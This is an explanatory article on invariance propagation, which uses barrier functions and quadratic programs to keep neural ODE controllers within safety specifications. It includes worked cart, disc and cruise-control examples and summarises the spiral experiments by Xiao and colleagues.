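# Invariance propagation through neural networks: proving that a learned controller stays safe

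## What would it mean to guarantee the behaviour of a neural network controller?

Invariance propagation is a method for keeping a neural network's output within limits that an engineer sets in advance. It is part of a wider effort in control theory and machine learning to prove that a learned controller stays safe, which engineers have mostly had to check by testing.

A controller is a rule for choosing an action based on the condition of a physical system. Thermostats and the software that steers a driverless car are both controllers. The state x is a list of numbers describing what matters about the system at a given moment, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. The controller computes an action u = π(x), the action changes the state, and the controller then responds to the new state. Together, the controller and the system form a closed loop. If the physical system obeys dx/dt =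 f(x, u), where dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes, then the closed loop obeys dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). Many controllers instead act at discrete time steps, and for these Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as a map from one state to the next, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). A safety guarantee has to cover the whole loop in both cases, because the same steering command can be harmless on a dry road and dangerous on ice.

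A cart on a straight track with ends at −1 and 1 is a toy system that can show most of the ideas. The state x is the cart's position, and the controller sets the velocity u directly, so dx/dt = u. A specification is a requirement written as an inequality. Here the cart must stay on the track, so the specification is h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) = 1 − x². The function h is positive between the ends, zero at the ends and negative beyond them.

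### What testing leaves open

The obvious way to check a controller is to run it from many starting points. This can show that the controller is unsafe, since one bad run is enough, but it can't prove that the controller is safe. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network has effectively infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can try them all, and that networks which do well on a large sample can still fail in new situations.

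A simulation also covers only a finite time, and the system may leave the safe region shortly afterwards. Suppose the network has learned u = x near the middle of the track, so that it pushes the cart away from the centre. A cart that starts at 0.001 is at 0.001·eᵗ after t seconds. It has reached only 0.15 after five seconds, so it passes a five-second test, but it runs off the end just before the seventh second. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to checking trajectories.

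The other gap is the starting points that nobody tried. Without some assumption about how fast the controller's output can change between nearby states, a million safe runs do not limit what can happen in the next one. With such an assumption, samples can become part of a proof, because the result at each tested point limits what can happen in a small neighbourhood around it. Huang and colleagues use samples in this way. The neighbourhoods must then cover the whole region, and the proof depends on the assumption as much as on the tests.

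### Layers, and networks that are differential equations

A standard neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function σ to every entry, so the next layer receives σ(Wz + b). A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The sensible cart controller u = −x needs only two layers. The first computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second computes ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. Real controllers have far more units, with weights set by training, and we cannot tell how they behave just by looking at the weights.

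Some networks have layers that only add a correction to their input list h, so the output is h + f(h, θ), where θ stands for the layer's weights. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) considers the limit of such a network as the number of layers grows and the corrections shrink. In this limit, the steps become continuous motion described by dh/dt = f(h, t, θ), an ordinary differential equation (ODE) whose right-hand side is a neural network. This model, called a neural ODE, takes a starting state as input and outputs the state at some later time, which a numerical solver computes to a chosen accuracy. The right-hand side is usually an ordinary chain of layers.

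Neural ODEs turn up in two roles, and a guarantee means something different in each.

In one role, the neural ODE is a model whose output is the state. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) gives an example where the state can directly represent an observed quantity, the proportion of households with concrete-structured homes. A natural specification would require this proportion to stay between 0 and 1. Here the network defines the entire law of motion, so anyone who has the weights knows the system exactly.

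In the other role, the network is a controller, and its output acts on a physical system such as the car or the cart. The specification then concerns that system, whose motion depends on physics that the network does not contain. Huang and colleagues combine the known equations of the physical system with the neural controller and treat the resulting closed loop as one neural ODE, so the same theorems cover both roles. However, part of the ODE's right-hand side is then a human-written model of the physical system, and the proof is about that model.

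### Forward invariance and Nagumo's condition

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. With the controller u = −x, the cart obeys dx/dt = −x, so its position is x(t) = x(0)·e⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero from either side. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore forward invariant, because any cart that starts there stays there. The interval [0.5, 1] is not, because the cart drifts below 0.5. Under the bad controller u = x, [−1, 1] is not forward invariant. An image classifier's insensitivity to rotating or shifting a picture is also called invariance, but it is an unrelated property.

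For the cart, we could settle the question with a formula for x(t). Almost no system with a neural network has such a formula, but we can decide forward invariance without solving the equation. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed how in a 1942 paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. A continuous path cannot leave a closed set without passing through its boundary, so it should be enough to check that the motion at the boundary does not point outwards.

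When the set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0, Nagumo's condition is that dh/dt, the rate at which h changes along the motion, is at least 0 wherever h(x) = 0. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x), where f is now the closed-loop velocity and ∇h, the gradient of h, points in the direction in which h grows fastest. For the cart with u = −x, the rate is −2x·(−x) = 2x², which equals 2 at both ends of the track, so the condition holds.

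*Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives two assumptions under which this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The gradient of h must not vanish anywhere on the boundary, and the differential equation must have only one solution from each starting point. Both assumptions matter. For example, the first is violated when the safe set x ≥ 0 is described by h(x) = x³. If the state moves at dx/dt = −1, it leaves the set, but the condition still holds because the gradient 3x², and therefore dh/dt, is zero at the boundary x = 0. If the same set is described by h(x) = x, dh/dt at the boundary is −1 and the check correctly fails.

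Solutions can also fail to be unique. The equation dw/dt = −3w^(2/3), started at w = 0, has one solution that stays at zero forever and another, w = −t³, that leaves the set w ≥ 0 at once. Both have zero velocity at the boundary, so checking the velocity there does not distinguish them. In Nagumo's paper, if the velocity is merely continuous, his condition ensures that at least one solution from each point remains in the set for a while. To conclude that every solution remains, he added a bound on how fast the velocity can change between a point outside the set and the nearest point of the set.

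Neural networks usually satisfy a bound of this kind. Chen and colleagues note that solutions of a neural ODE are unique if its weights are finite and its activation functions are Lipschitz. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, which is true of both ReLU and the smooth function tanh. For the same reasoning to apply to a closed loop, the equations describing the physical system must also be Lipschitz.

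### Barrier functions

A condition that applies only on the boundary is awkward for designing a controller, because the controller can do anything until the system reaches the boundary and must then correct abruptly. Konda and colleagues observe that this can make the controller discontinuous and sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

Barrier functions spread the demand over the whole set. The function h is a barrier function for the closed loop if

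dh/dt + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

for some increasing function α with α(0) = 0. On the boundary h is zero, hence α(h) is zero, and the inequality reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. Inside the set α(h) is positive, so h may fall, but only at a limited rate, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

For the cart with α(h) = h, the inequality is −2xu + 1 − x² ≥ 0. At the centre of the track, it does not restrict the velocity. The cart may move outwards at up to 0.75 at x = 0.5 and up to about 0.11 at x = 0.9, and it may not move outwards at all at x = 1.

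If α(h) = kh with k positive, there is also a direct proof of safety that does not use Nagumo's theorem. Multiplying h by e^(kt) and differentiating gives e^(kt)·(dh/dt + kh), which the inequality makes non-negative. So e^(kt)·h never decreases, and h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−kt). A state that starts strictly inside the set can therefore approach the boundary but never reach it. If the state starts exactly on the boundary, proving safety also requires either that the inequality also hold just outside the set or that Nagumo's assumptions about gradients and unique solutions hold.

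A choice of α that meets the definition can still fail to guarantee safety. In the example with h(x) = x³ and dx/dt = −1, the choice α(h) = 3h^(2/3) is increasing, vanishes at zero and satisfies the barrier inequality throughout the safe set, yet the state still leaves the set. Konda and colleagues show that the state stays in the safe set if α is Lipschitz near zero and the inequality holds on the whole domain, including outside the safe set. Their result needs no assumption on the gradient of h.

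When the action is not yet fixed, the inequality only has to hold for some permitted u at each state, and h is then called a control barrier function. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace how this form replaced an older, stricter one, which required dh/dt ≥ 0 and so prevented the system from moving closer to the boundary. They also report that the newer form is not very restrictive. If the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, and some controller keeps the set forward invariant, then h meets the barrier condition on that set for some α. If the inequality also holds outside the set, h must increase there, so a system pushed out by noise moves back towards the set.

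### Lyapunov functions

Control theorists had an older tool for a related job, the Lyapunov function, which is a function V that never increases as the system moves (dV/dt ≤ 0). If V starts at or below c, it stays there, so each region V(x) ≤ c is forward invariant. For example, V(x) = x² works for dx/dt = −x because it falls at the rate 2x². Usually V is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere. If it also strictly decreases everywhere except at that point, the system settles there. Discrete time has no derivative, so Li and colleagues compare V at one state with V at the next.

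A Lyapunov function proves more than safety requires, because it makes every one of its regions forward invariant, whereas a barrier function protects one set and leaves the system free to move inside it. With the controller u = x − x³, the cart drifts away from the centre and slows to a halt at the ends of the track. Here dh/dt = −2x²h, which on the track is never below −2h, so h is a barrier function with α(h) = 2h and the cart never leaves. But x² grows along the motion, and a cart that starts in [−0.5, 0.5] can leave that smaller interval. If we required x² to be a Lyapunov function, we would therefore reject a controller that keeps the cart on the track. Ames and colleagues criticise Lyapunov-style safety conditions in general for the same reason. Still, when the task is to hold a system near a resting point, as in the balancing problem of Huang and colleagues, the stricter condition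 is roughly what the engineer wants.

### When a computer may declare a property proved

Both kinds of function replace a claim about infinitely long trajectories with an inequality that must hold at each point of a region. The region still contains infinitely many points, and the inequality involves a neural network. A program called a verifier checks the inequality, so the proof is only as reliable as the verifier's answers.

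A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each property it accepts as input is true or false. Liu and colleagues say that a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when there is a violation. They list termination, meaning that the program finishes after finitely many steps, as a separate property.

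Suppose a specification limits an output to at most 1, and the largest value the network can actually produce is 0.8. A fast verifier may find only an upper bound on that value. If the bound is 0.95, the property is proved. If it is 1.1, the verifier cannot prove the property, even though it is true, and should answer "unknown". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. A verifier whose estimate could fall below the true maximum, for example to 0.7, would be unsound, and its certificates would be worthless for safety. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but several give up completeness for speed and so leave some true properties unproved.

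### Two directions through the network

The inequality links the specification on the network's output to its weights and inputs, and one can work on it from either end.

With the weights fixed, bound propagation carries a set of inputs forwards through the layers to obtain guaranteed bounds on the outputs. In the two-layer controller for the cart, positions between 0.9 and 1 make the first unit lie between 0.9 and 1 and the second equal to zero, so the velocity lies between −1 and −0.9. This single calculation shows that the cart moves inwards from every position in that range.

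*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced invariance propagation under that name. The method works backwards from a specification on the output to a condition on weights or inputs that keeps the safe set forward invariant. Suppose the cart's controller is u = wx, where the weight w may change while the cart runs. With α(h) = h, the barrier inequality becomes −2wx² + 1 − x² ≥ 0, which limits w from above. The weight can be at most 1.5 when the cart is at 0.5, and at most 0 at the end of the track.

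The forward calculation doesn't change the controller and can be finished before the cart starts. The upper limit on w changes as the cart moves, so something has to enforce it throughout the run.

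## How is a safety requirement passed back from a network's output to its weights or inputs?

In the cart example, a single weight had an upper limit that changed as the cart moved. Xiao and colleagues give a general procedure for finding and enforcing such limits. They define invariance propagation as any procedure that takes a specification h(x) ≥ 0 on a neural ODE's output and finds a constraint Ψ(d) ≥ 0 on another quantity d, such that the output keeps meeting the specification as long as the constraint holds. The quantity d can be a chosen subset of the weights, an external input to the network, or an auxiliary variable that the engineer adds.

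Because the layers of a neural ODE compute the velocity dx/dt and not the state x, the weights do not appear in h(x). They first appear in dh/dt, so the method works with the barrier inequality dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 rather than the specification.

### A linear output layer

The last layer usually has no activation function, so the velocity is dx/dt = Wz, where z is the list of numbers leaving the last hidden layer and W is the matrix of output weights. (Xiao and colleagues leave out the constant terms to keep the notation short.) The engineer chooses some columns of W to be adjustable, W_P, and leaves the others, W_N, at their trained values. If we split z in the same way, the barrier inequality becomes

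∇h(x)·(W_P z_P) + ∇h(x)·(W_N z_N) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

At any moment we know x, and from x we can compute z, ∇h and α(h). The only unknowns are the entries of W_P, and each is multiplied by a known number. So the constraint is linear in the adjustable weights, however nonlinear the earlier layers are.

Theorem 3.3 of Xiao and colleagues states that the neural ODE is forward invariant if the adjustable weights satisfy this inequality, for some α, at every x with h(x) ≥ 0. The proof is short because the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition on the boundary.

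Many weights may satisfy the inequality, so Xiao and colleagues choose the ones closest to the trained values W_P† by minimising ‖W_P − W_P†‖² subject to the constraint. This is a quadratic program (QP), which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints and can be solved quickly with existing solvers. They present it as one possible way to enforce the constraint.

### Steering a point around a disc

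Suppose the output is a point in the plane that must stay out of the unit disc, so h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The point is at (1.1, 0), where h = 0.21 and ∇h = (2.2, 0). The last hidden layer outputs (1, 0.5), and the first row of output weights is (−0.8, −0.4), so the first component of the velocity is −0.8·1 − 0.4·0.5 = −1. If the second row produces 0.5, the velocity is (−1, 0.5) and the point is moving toward the disc.

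Take α(h) = 5h. Then dh/dt = 2.2·(−1) = −2.2 and α(h) = 1.05, so the left-hand side of the inequality is −1.15 and the condition fails.

The repair must raise the first velocity component by at least 0.523, to −1.05/2.2, or about −0.477. This component is the first row multiplied by (1, 0.5). The smallest sufficient change to the row is a multiple of (1, 0.5), because any part at right angles to that direction would make the change larger without affecting the velocity. The multiple is 0.523/(1² + 0.5²), or about 0.418, and the repaired row is about (−0.382, −0.191). The point still approaches the disc, but at less than half the speed.

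*Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (Ames, Notomista and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula that produces the same answer. The formula gives the smallest change v that satisfies one linear constraint, p·v ≥ d. If d is zero or negative, no change is needed. Otherwise, v = d·p/‖p‖². In the example, d is the shortfall of 1.15, and p = (2.2, 1.1) lists how strongly each weight in the first row affects dh/dt.

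The formula fails when p is zero and d is positive, because the adjustable weights then have no effect on dh/dt. This would happen at (1.1, 0) if only the second row were adjustable, since the second velocity component does not change h there. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise choosing weights that can change every component of the output.

Adjusting fewer weights also makes each change larger. If only the second weight of the first row were adjusted, it would have to change from −0.4 to about 0.645, more than twice the total distance the two weights move when both are adjusted. Xiao and colleagues warn that large changes may reduce accuracy when the learning task is complicated.

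The choice of α determines how early the repairs begin. Suppose the trained network would bring the point straight in along the horizontal axis at speed 1. With α(h) = 5h, the QP begins to change the weights when the point is 1.22 from the centre. With α(h) = h, it begins at 2.41, far from the disc, where the trained behaviour was harmless. Both choices are safe, but control engineers would call the second conservative, because it gives up more performance than safety requires. In their experiments with disc-shaped obstacles, Xiao and colleagues used α(h) = 10h when they repaired the output layer of an already trained network.

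When the point moves, z changes and the computer solves a new QP. It always measures distance from the trained weights, not from the last repaired ones, so the QP returns the trained weights unchanged as soon as they satisfy the inequality again.

### Why hidden layers are harder

An activation function lies between the weights of a hidden layer and the velocity. A small example with one weight is dx/dt = tanh(θ) with the specification h(x) = 1 − x, so x must not exceed 1. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. With α(h) = h, the barrier inequality is

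1 − x − tanh(θ) ≥ 0,

which is not linear in θ.

If there were only one weight, we could find its permitted values by inverting tanh. This doesn't work when hundreds of weights feed many units, and the set of permitted weights may have a complicated shape. Finding the nearest permitted weights is then a nonlinear program. Xiao and colleagues reject this approach because such programs are hard and slow to solve, and because it would not let them include the safety constraint in the training loop.

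The solution is to choose how fast the weight changes instead of its value. Adding an equation such as dθ/dt = u makes the weight part of the system's state, and u becomes the quantity to choose. The barrier inequality does not contain u, so we have to differentiate once more to make u appear. Control theorists had already worked out how to do this safely.

### Relative degree and high-order barrier functions

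The relative degree of a specification is the number of times we must differentiate it along the system's motion before the control input appears. Xiao and Belta (2019) use cruise control as an example in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. A car with speed v follows another that drives at a constant speed v₀. The controller sets the following car's acceleration u and must keep the gap between the cars above a minimum δ. Let b be the gap minus δ. Then db/dt = v₀ − v, which does not contain u, so an ordinary barrier inequality does not constrain u. The second derivative is −u, so the relative degree is 2.

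Xiao and Belta build a chain of functions. The first is ψ₀ = b, and each later one applies the barrier construction to the one before it:

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀), ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁), and so on.

The chain stops at ψₘ, where m is the relative degree and the input first appears. The function b is a high-order control barrier function if, wherever ψ₀ to ψₘ₋₁ are all non-negative, some permitted input makes ψₘ non-negative. The proof of safety works backward along the chain. If ψ₂ never becomes negative, then ψ₁ satisfies a barrier inequality and stays non-negative, and by the same argument so does ψ₀.

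For the two cars, let α₁ and α₂ both be multiplication by 1 per second. Suppose the gap exceeds the minimum by 10 m and the following car closes at 5 m/s. Then ψ₁ = −5 + 10 = 5 and ψ₂ = −u − 5 + 5 = −u, so the car may not accelerate. If the margin is 6 m, then ψ₁ = 1 and ψ₂ = −u − 4, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

At a margin of 4 m with the same closing speed, ψ₁ is −1. The gap is still legal, but the car is closing too fast for the theorem to apply. The theorem shows only that a system that starts in the set where b and ψ₁ are both non-negative stays there. Xiao and Belta note that if b is strictly positive at the start, a suitable α₁ can always make ψ₁ non-negative too. No α₁ can do this if b is zero and falling.

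The definition of relative degree also leaves open whether the input's coefficient may be zero at some states. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) distinguishes a uniform relative degree, where the coefficient is non-zero everywhere, from a weaker "least relative degree", which only requires the input to be absent from the earlier derivatives. The gap between the two cars has uniform relative degree 2, because the coefficient of u is always −1. The disc specification has only a least relative degree with respect to the output weights, because these weights disappear from dh/dt whenever the hidden layer's outputs are all zero.

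### Making the weights part of the state

For the tanh example, the chain with α₁ and α₂ both equal to multiplication by 1 is

ψ₁ = 1 − x − tanh(θ),

ψ₂ = −(1 − tanh²(θ))·u − tanh(θ) + ψ₁.

The factor 1 − tanh²(θ) is the slope of tanh. It is nonlinear in θ, but we know θ at each moment, so the factor is a number and ψ₂ ≥ 0 is a linear constraint on u. At x = 0 and θ = 0.5, u can be at most about 0.10, so the weight may still grow slowly. At x = 0.5 with the same weight, u can be at most about −0.54, so the weight must already be falling.

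Because the weight is now a state, it cannot jump. At x = 0.5 and θ = 1, ψ₁ is about −0.26, so the guarantee does not cover this starting point, even though x is well below 1. Doubling α₁ raises ψ₁ to about 0.24, which brings the point under the guarantee. At x = 1 and θ = 0.5, x is about to cross the limit, and no α₁ helps. Someone who could set the weight directly would set it to zero.

For a general network, Xiao and colleagues write the adjustable weights of a hidden layer as one long list θ and attach the auxiliary linear system

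dθ/dt = Aθ + Bu.

The matrices A and B must make this system controllable, which means that some choice of u can steer the weights from any values to any others in finite time. The simplest choice is A = 0 and B equal to the identity matrix, which gives dθ/dt = u. Xiao and colleagues report that other choices made little difference in their experience, since neither the weights nor u have limits. With f for the velocity that the network computes, the second function in the chain is

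ψ₂ = (∂ψ₁/∂x)·f + (∇h·∂f/∂θ)·(Aθ + Bu) + α₂(ψ₁).

Theorem 3.4 states that the neural ODE is forward invariant if u satisfies ψ₂ ≥ 0 wherever h and ψ₁ are non-negative. The proof uses the two-step argument from the cruise-control case, including the assumption that ψ₁ is non-negative at the start.

The factor ∇h·∂f/∂θ measures how strongly each weight affects dh/dt. We compute it with the chain rule, working from the output back through the layers to the chosen weights, as training algorithms do. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the method as backpropagating invariance constraints through the network. The backward pass produces derivatives at the current state rather than a set of safe values for each intermediate layer, so it must be repeated whenever the state changes. The formula also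 contains derivatives of the network with respect to x, which is one reason Xiao and colleagues require smooth activation functions.

Researchers added integrators to control inputs before they added them to network weights. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs* (Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues, 2022) uses this method on a wheeled robot that must avoid an obstacle. The robot's driving force appears after two differentiations and its steering input after three, so a second-order constraint would let the robot avoid the obstacle only by changing speed. Differentiating a third time brings in the steering but also the rate of change of the force, so the paper makes the force a state and optimises over its rate of change.

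Ames, Notomista and colleagues had used an integrator in 2020 for systems whose velocity depends nonlinearly on the input, the same difficulty that tanh causes here. They add that integration smooths the abrupt changes in slope that QP solutions tend to have, and that the engineer can limit the input with another barrier function because the input is now a state.

Such limits can conflict with the safety constraint, and the designer must decide which to relax. In *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, the weights have no limits and the safety constraint is strict. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), which covers controllers of physical machines, the QP enforces the actuator limits, including limits on how fast each command may change, and relaxes the safety constraint if necessary. The QP had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a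 racing evaluation. The actuator limits hold exactly, but the safety of the state is only approximate, because the safety constraint can be relaxed and the barrier function is learned.

### Pulling the weights back

In a linear output layer, the repair ends by itself when the danger has passed. A hidden weight with its own equation of motion stays wherever u has left it, so the network could slowly lose what it learned. Xiao and colleagues therefore give each adjustable weight a Lyapunov function,

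V_j = (θ_j − θ_j†)²,

where θ_j† is the trained value. If dV_j/dt + εV_j ≤ 0 with ε positive, V_j shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt) and the weight returns to its trained value.

Near an obstacle this demand can clash with safety, which may require the weight to move away from its trained value. The QP for hidden layers resolves the clash with slack variables δ_j:

minimise ‖u‖² + Σ w_j δ_j², subject to ψ₂ ≥ 0 and dV_j/dt + εV_j ≤ δ_j for every j.

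A positive δ_j relaxes the Lyapunov condition but incurs a penalty weighted by w_j. The safety constraint has no slack, so the solver can never relax it to get a faster return.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the weights return exponentially fast when the slack is zero, which they assume whenever the two demands do not conflict. But the objective also penalizes u², and a little slack always reduces that penalty. Suppose that in the tanh example the trained weight is 0.5, the current weight is 0.2, and the safety constraint is far from active. With ε = 10 and w = 1, the values from their spiral experiment, the Lyapunov condition without slack would make the weight rise at 1.5 per second, but the QP's solution makes it rise at only about 0.4. Close to the trained value, the speed of return falls with the cube of the remaining distance, so the return is much slower than exponential. A larger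 w speeds it up. Safety is unaffected, but the network may behave differently from the trained one for longer than the proof suggests.

### The algorithm and its cost

In Algorithm 1 of Xiao and colleagues, the engineer first chooses the adjustable weights and writes the network as a symbolic function of those weights and the state. For an output layer, the engineer then sets up the QP with the first-order constraint. For a hidden layer, the engineer also defines the auxiliary system and the Lyapunov functions, and sets up the QP with the second-order constraint.

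While the network runs, the computer solves the QP at the current state at every step of the numerical solver. It then sets the weights to the result or, for a hidden layer, holds u constant over the step and integrates the auxiliary system to get the new weights. Finally, it uses those weights to advance the state. The theorems assume that the constraint holds at every instant, but the computer checks it only at each step.

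The time to solve each QP grows as q³, where q is the number of unknowns. For an output layer, q is the number of adjustable weights. For a hidden layer, q is twice that number because each weight adds a slack variable, so adjusting the same number of weights takes about eight times as long by this estimate. The network in the spiral experiment has 50 hidden units and two outputs, so it has 100 output weights. Adjusting all of them gives q³ = 10⁶, which is small. Adjusting 10,000 output weights would give q³ = 10¹² at every step.

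This growth is the practical reason for adjusting only a subset of the weights. Adding specifications requires less extra computation than adding weights, because each specification adds a constraint but no new unknowns. Xiao and colleagues say that the increase is not significant, and that the QP has an explicit solution when there are only a few specifications. With a single specification, the formula from the disc example applies to an output layer, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

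### Changing the input instead of the weights

Some neural ODEs receive an external input I, such as a sensor reading, and the method can adjust this input while leaving the weights alone. Xiao and colleagues describe two ways to do it. One is to build the network in the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·I,

where f and g are both neural networks. The velocity is then linear in I, the barrier inequality is linear in I too, and a QP finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies it.

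The other way works with any network but puts an auxiliary system in front of it. The network receives y instead of I, where dy/dt = Ay + BI, and the second-order construction applies. The network therefore responds to a lagged version of the input. Two differential equations now feed into one another. Xiao and colleagues call this a stacked neural ODE and leave the study of its performance to later work.

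Their driving example uses the first form. The input is a lidar scan, a list of 100 distances that a laser sensor measures in all directions around the car, and the QP alters the scan slightly before the network receives it. This does not distort the positions of the two cars used in the barrier inequality, because Xiao and colleagues assume that those come from other sources, such as GPS or communication between vehicles. The QP adjusts the 100 numbers in the scan only to influence the network's output.

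### From a vehicle's state to the network's output

In the driving example, the specification concerns the car's position, but the network outputs the command to the car. Xiao and colleagues therefore build the chain twice, first through the vehicle and then through the network (Appendix D).

Let y be the vehicle's state, with dy/dt = F(y, x), where the command x is the output of the neural ODE. Safety requires b(y) ≥ 0. The first chain starts from b and ends at the function in which x appears. This function becomes the network's output specification, h(x, y) ≥ 0. The vehicle stays safe as long as this specification holds and the earlier functions in the chain start non-negative. The second chain starts from h and continues until the chosen weights or inputs appear.

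The two cars from before show how this works. Let the network's output be the acceleration a. With the same α₁ and α₂, the first chain gives

h = −a + 2(v₀ − v) + b.

With a margin of 6 m, a closing speed of 5 m/s and the car braking at 5 m/s², h is 5 − 10 + 6 = 1, so the command is safe at this moment. The layers of the neural ODE compute da/dt, so we differentiate h once more. With α(h) = h, the barrier inequality becomes

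−da/dt − 2a + (v₀ − v) + h ≥ 0,

which limits da/dt to at most 6 m/s² per second. The network may ease off the brakes, but no faster than this. If da/dt comes from a linear output layer, the limit is again a linear constraint on its weights.

The order of the barrier function grows with each stage. Xiao and colleagues calculate it as the relative degree of the safety requirement with respect to the command, plus the number of stacked neural ODEs, plus one if the adjustable weights are in a nonlinear layer. For the two cars and a linear output layer, the order is three.

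Ordinary barrier-function controllers find the safe command by solving a QP, which requires the vehicle's velocity to be linear in the command. Here F can be nonlinear in x, because the QP's variables are the weights or inputs that determine dx/dt, not x itself. The engineer still has to know F, because the first chain differentiates b along the vehicle's motion. Xiao and colleagues say their method extends barrier functions to systems with unknown dynamics, but this is true only when the neural ODE is itself the model of the system.

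### Training through the QP

These repairs can be applied to a network after ordinary training, but someone then has to choose every α by hand. With α(h) = kh, a small k makes the repairs start too early, and good values are hard to choose when there are many specifications.

Xiao and colleagues learn these values with a differentiable QP, which Amos and Kolter introduced in 2017. This technique computes how the QP's solution changes when the numbers that define the problem change. In the disc example, the repaired first velocity component is −0.21k/2.2, or about −0.095k, as long as k is below about 10.5. Above that value, the trained weights are already acceptable and k has no effect. If the point approaches the disc faster in the training data than the repaired network allows, the training algorithm uses the gradient of the prediction error with respect to k to raise k.

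When the QP adjusts an external input, it acts like another layer alongside the network, and standard gradient descent can train both together. Training is harder when the QP adjusts the weights, because it replaces the weights that training is meant to improve. Xiao and colleagues therefore first train the network as usual to get weights θ†. They then train the parameters of the α functions through the QP, so that the repaired weights stay as close to θ† as possible. The two stages can also alternate.

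The 2026 survey also covers a different approach, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the barrier inequality fails. The penalty encourages the network to be safe on the training data, but nothing enforces the inequality after training. With the QP, any positive k gives a valid barrier inequality. A poor choice of k therefore makes the network less accurate but not unsafe, provided the QP has a solution and the starting conditions hold.

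These parameters can also affect whether the QP has a solution. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) examines this problem for BarrierNet, an earlier design that places a differentiable QP with trainable multipliers in a neural controller. Where α is zero, its multiplier has no effect, so training cannot relax the constraint. The QP may then become infeasible because the safety constraints conflict with each other or with the limits on the control.

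## What did the experiments on invariance propagation show?

Xiao and colleagues tested invariance propagation on four tasks, all in simulation or on data generated from formulas. A plain neural ODE violated its specification in every task, while the one repaired by invariance propagation satisfied it. The repairs took extra computing time but reduced accuracy only slightly. But the networks were small, and the driving test added noise only to a sensor that the safety constraint does not use.

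### A spiral with two forbidden discs

The network in this task learns a curve that spirals towards the origin. The underlying equations are dx/dt = −0.1x³ − 2y³ and dy/dt = 2x³ − 0.1y³, and the training data are 1,000 points on the solution that starts at (2, 0). The predicted curve must stay out of two discs of radius 0.2. Each disc has a specification, h ≥ 0, where h is the squared distance from the disc's centre minus 0.04.

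Xiao and colleagues adjusted between 6 and 100 weights, either in the output layer or in the hidden layer:

| Adjusted weights | Lowest value of h | Mean squared error | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.031 | 0.510 | 0.003 |
| 6 output | 0.0002 | 0.441 | 0.007 |
| 20 output | 0.0002 | 0.442 | 0.010 |
| 60 output | 0.0002 | 0.442 | 0.017 |
| 100 output | 0.0002 | 0.442 | 0.025 |
| 6 hidden | 0.003 | 0.393 | 0.025 |
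| 20 hidden | 0.001 | 0.391 | 0.030 |
| 60 hidden | 0.0004 | 0.387 | 0.044 |
| 100 hidden | 0.0009 | 0.391 | 0.057 |

A value of −0.031 means the curve came within about 0.095 of a disc's centre, so the violation was substantial. With repairs to the output layer, the curve passed about 0.0005 outside the edge.

The published table gives no unit for time, so only the ratios are informative. Adjusting 100 output weights took about eight times as long as running the plain network, and adjusting 100 hidden weights took 19 times as long. Going from 6 to 100 weights multiplied the computation time by less than four in both layers. Under the cubic estimate for the QP, it would have increased more than 4,000-fold. Fixed costs, such as setting up the QP, probably dominate at this size, so these timings are a poor guide to how long the computation would take with thousands of weights.

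One likely reason the constraint reduced the error is that some of the training curves already avoided the discs. For the tests that included the constraint in training, Xiao and colleagues generated the data by making the smallest changes to two coefficients of the spiral's equations that satisfied a barrier inequality for each disc. If the true curve goes around a disc, pushing the prediction out of the disc can also bring it closer to that curve.

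They also repaired already trained networks by changing either 2 or 10 randomly chosen weights, and the curves from the two repairs were almost the same. The choice of α mattered more. With a poorly chosen α, the curve strayed far from the original even where no disc was near.

### Shielding, filters and BarrierNet on the same spiral

Xiao and colleagues then compared their method with three others. Shielding overrides unsafe outputs, a fixed filter corrects outputs through a barrier QP that training cannot adjust, and BarrierNet makes the QP trainable. They trained 100 models for each method.

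When Xiao and colleagues added the safety method after training, invariance propagation and BarrierNet both had an average error of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for the plain neural ODE, 0.55 for the fixed filter and 0.61 for shielding. BarrierNet and the filter had these errors when placed inside the neural ODE, where they can correct the motion as the solver computes it. Outside it, they needed less computation, but their errors rose to 1.04 and 1.27. The researchers report that invariance propagation worked about equally well in either place.

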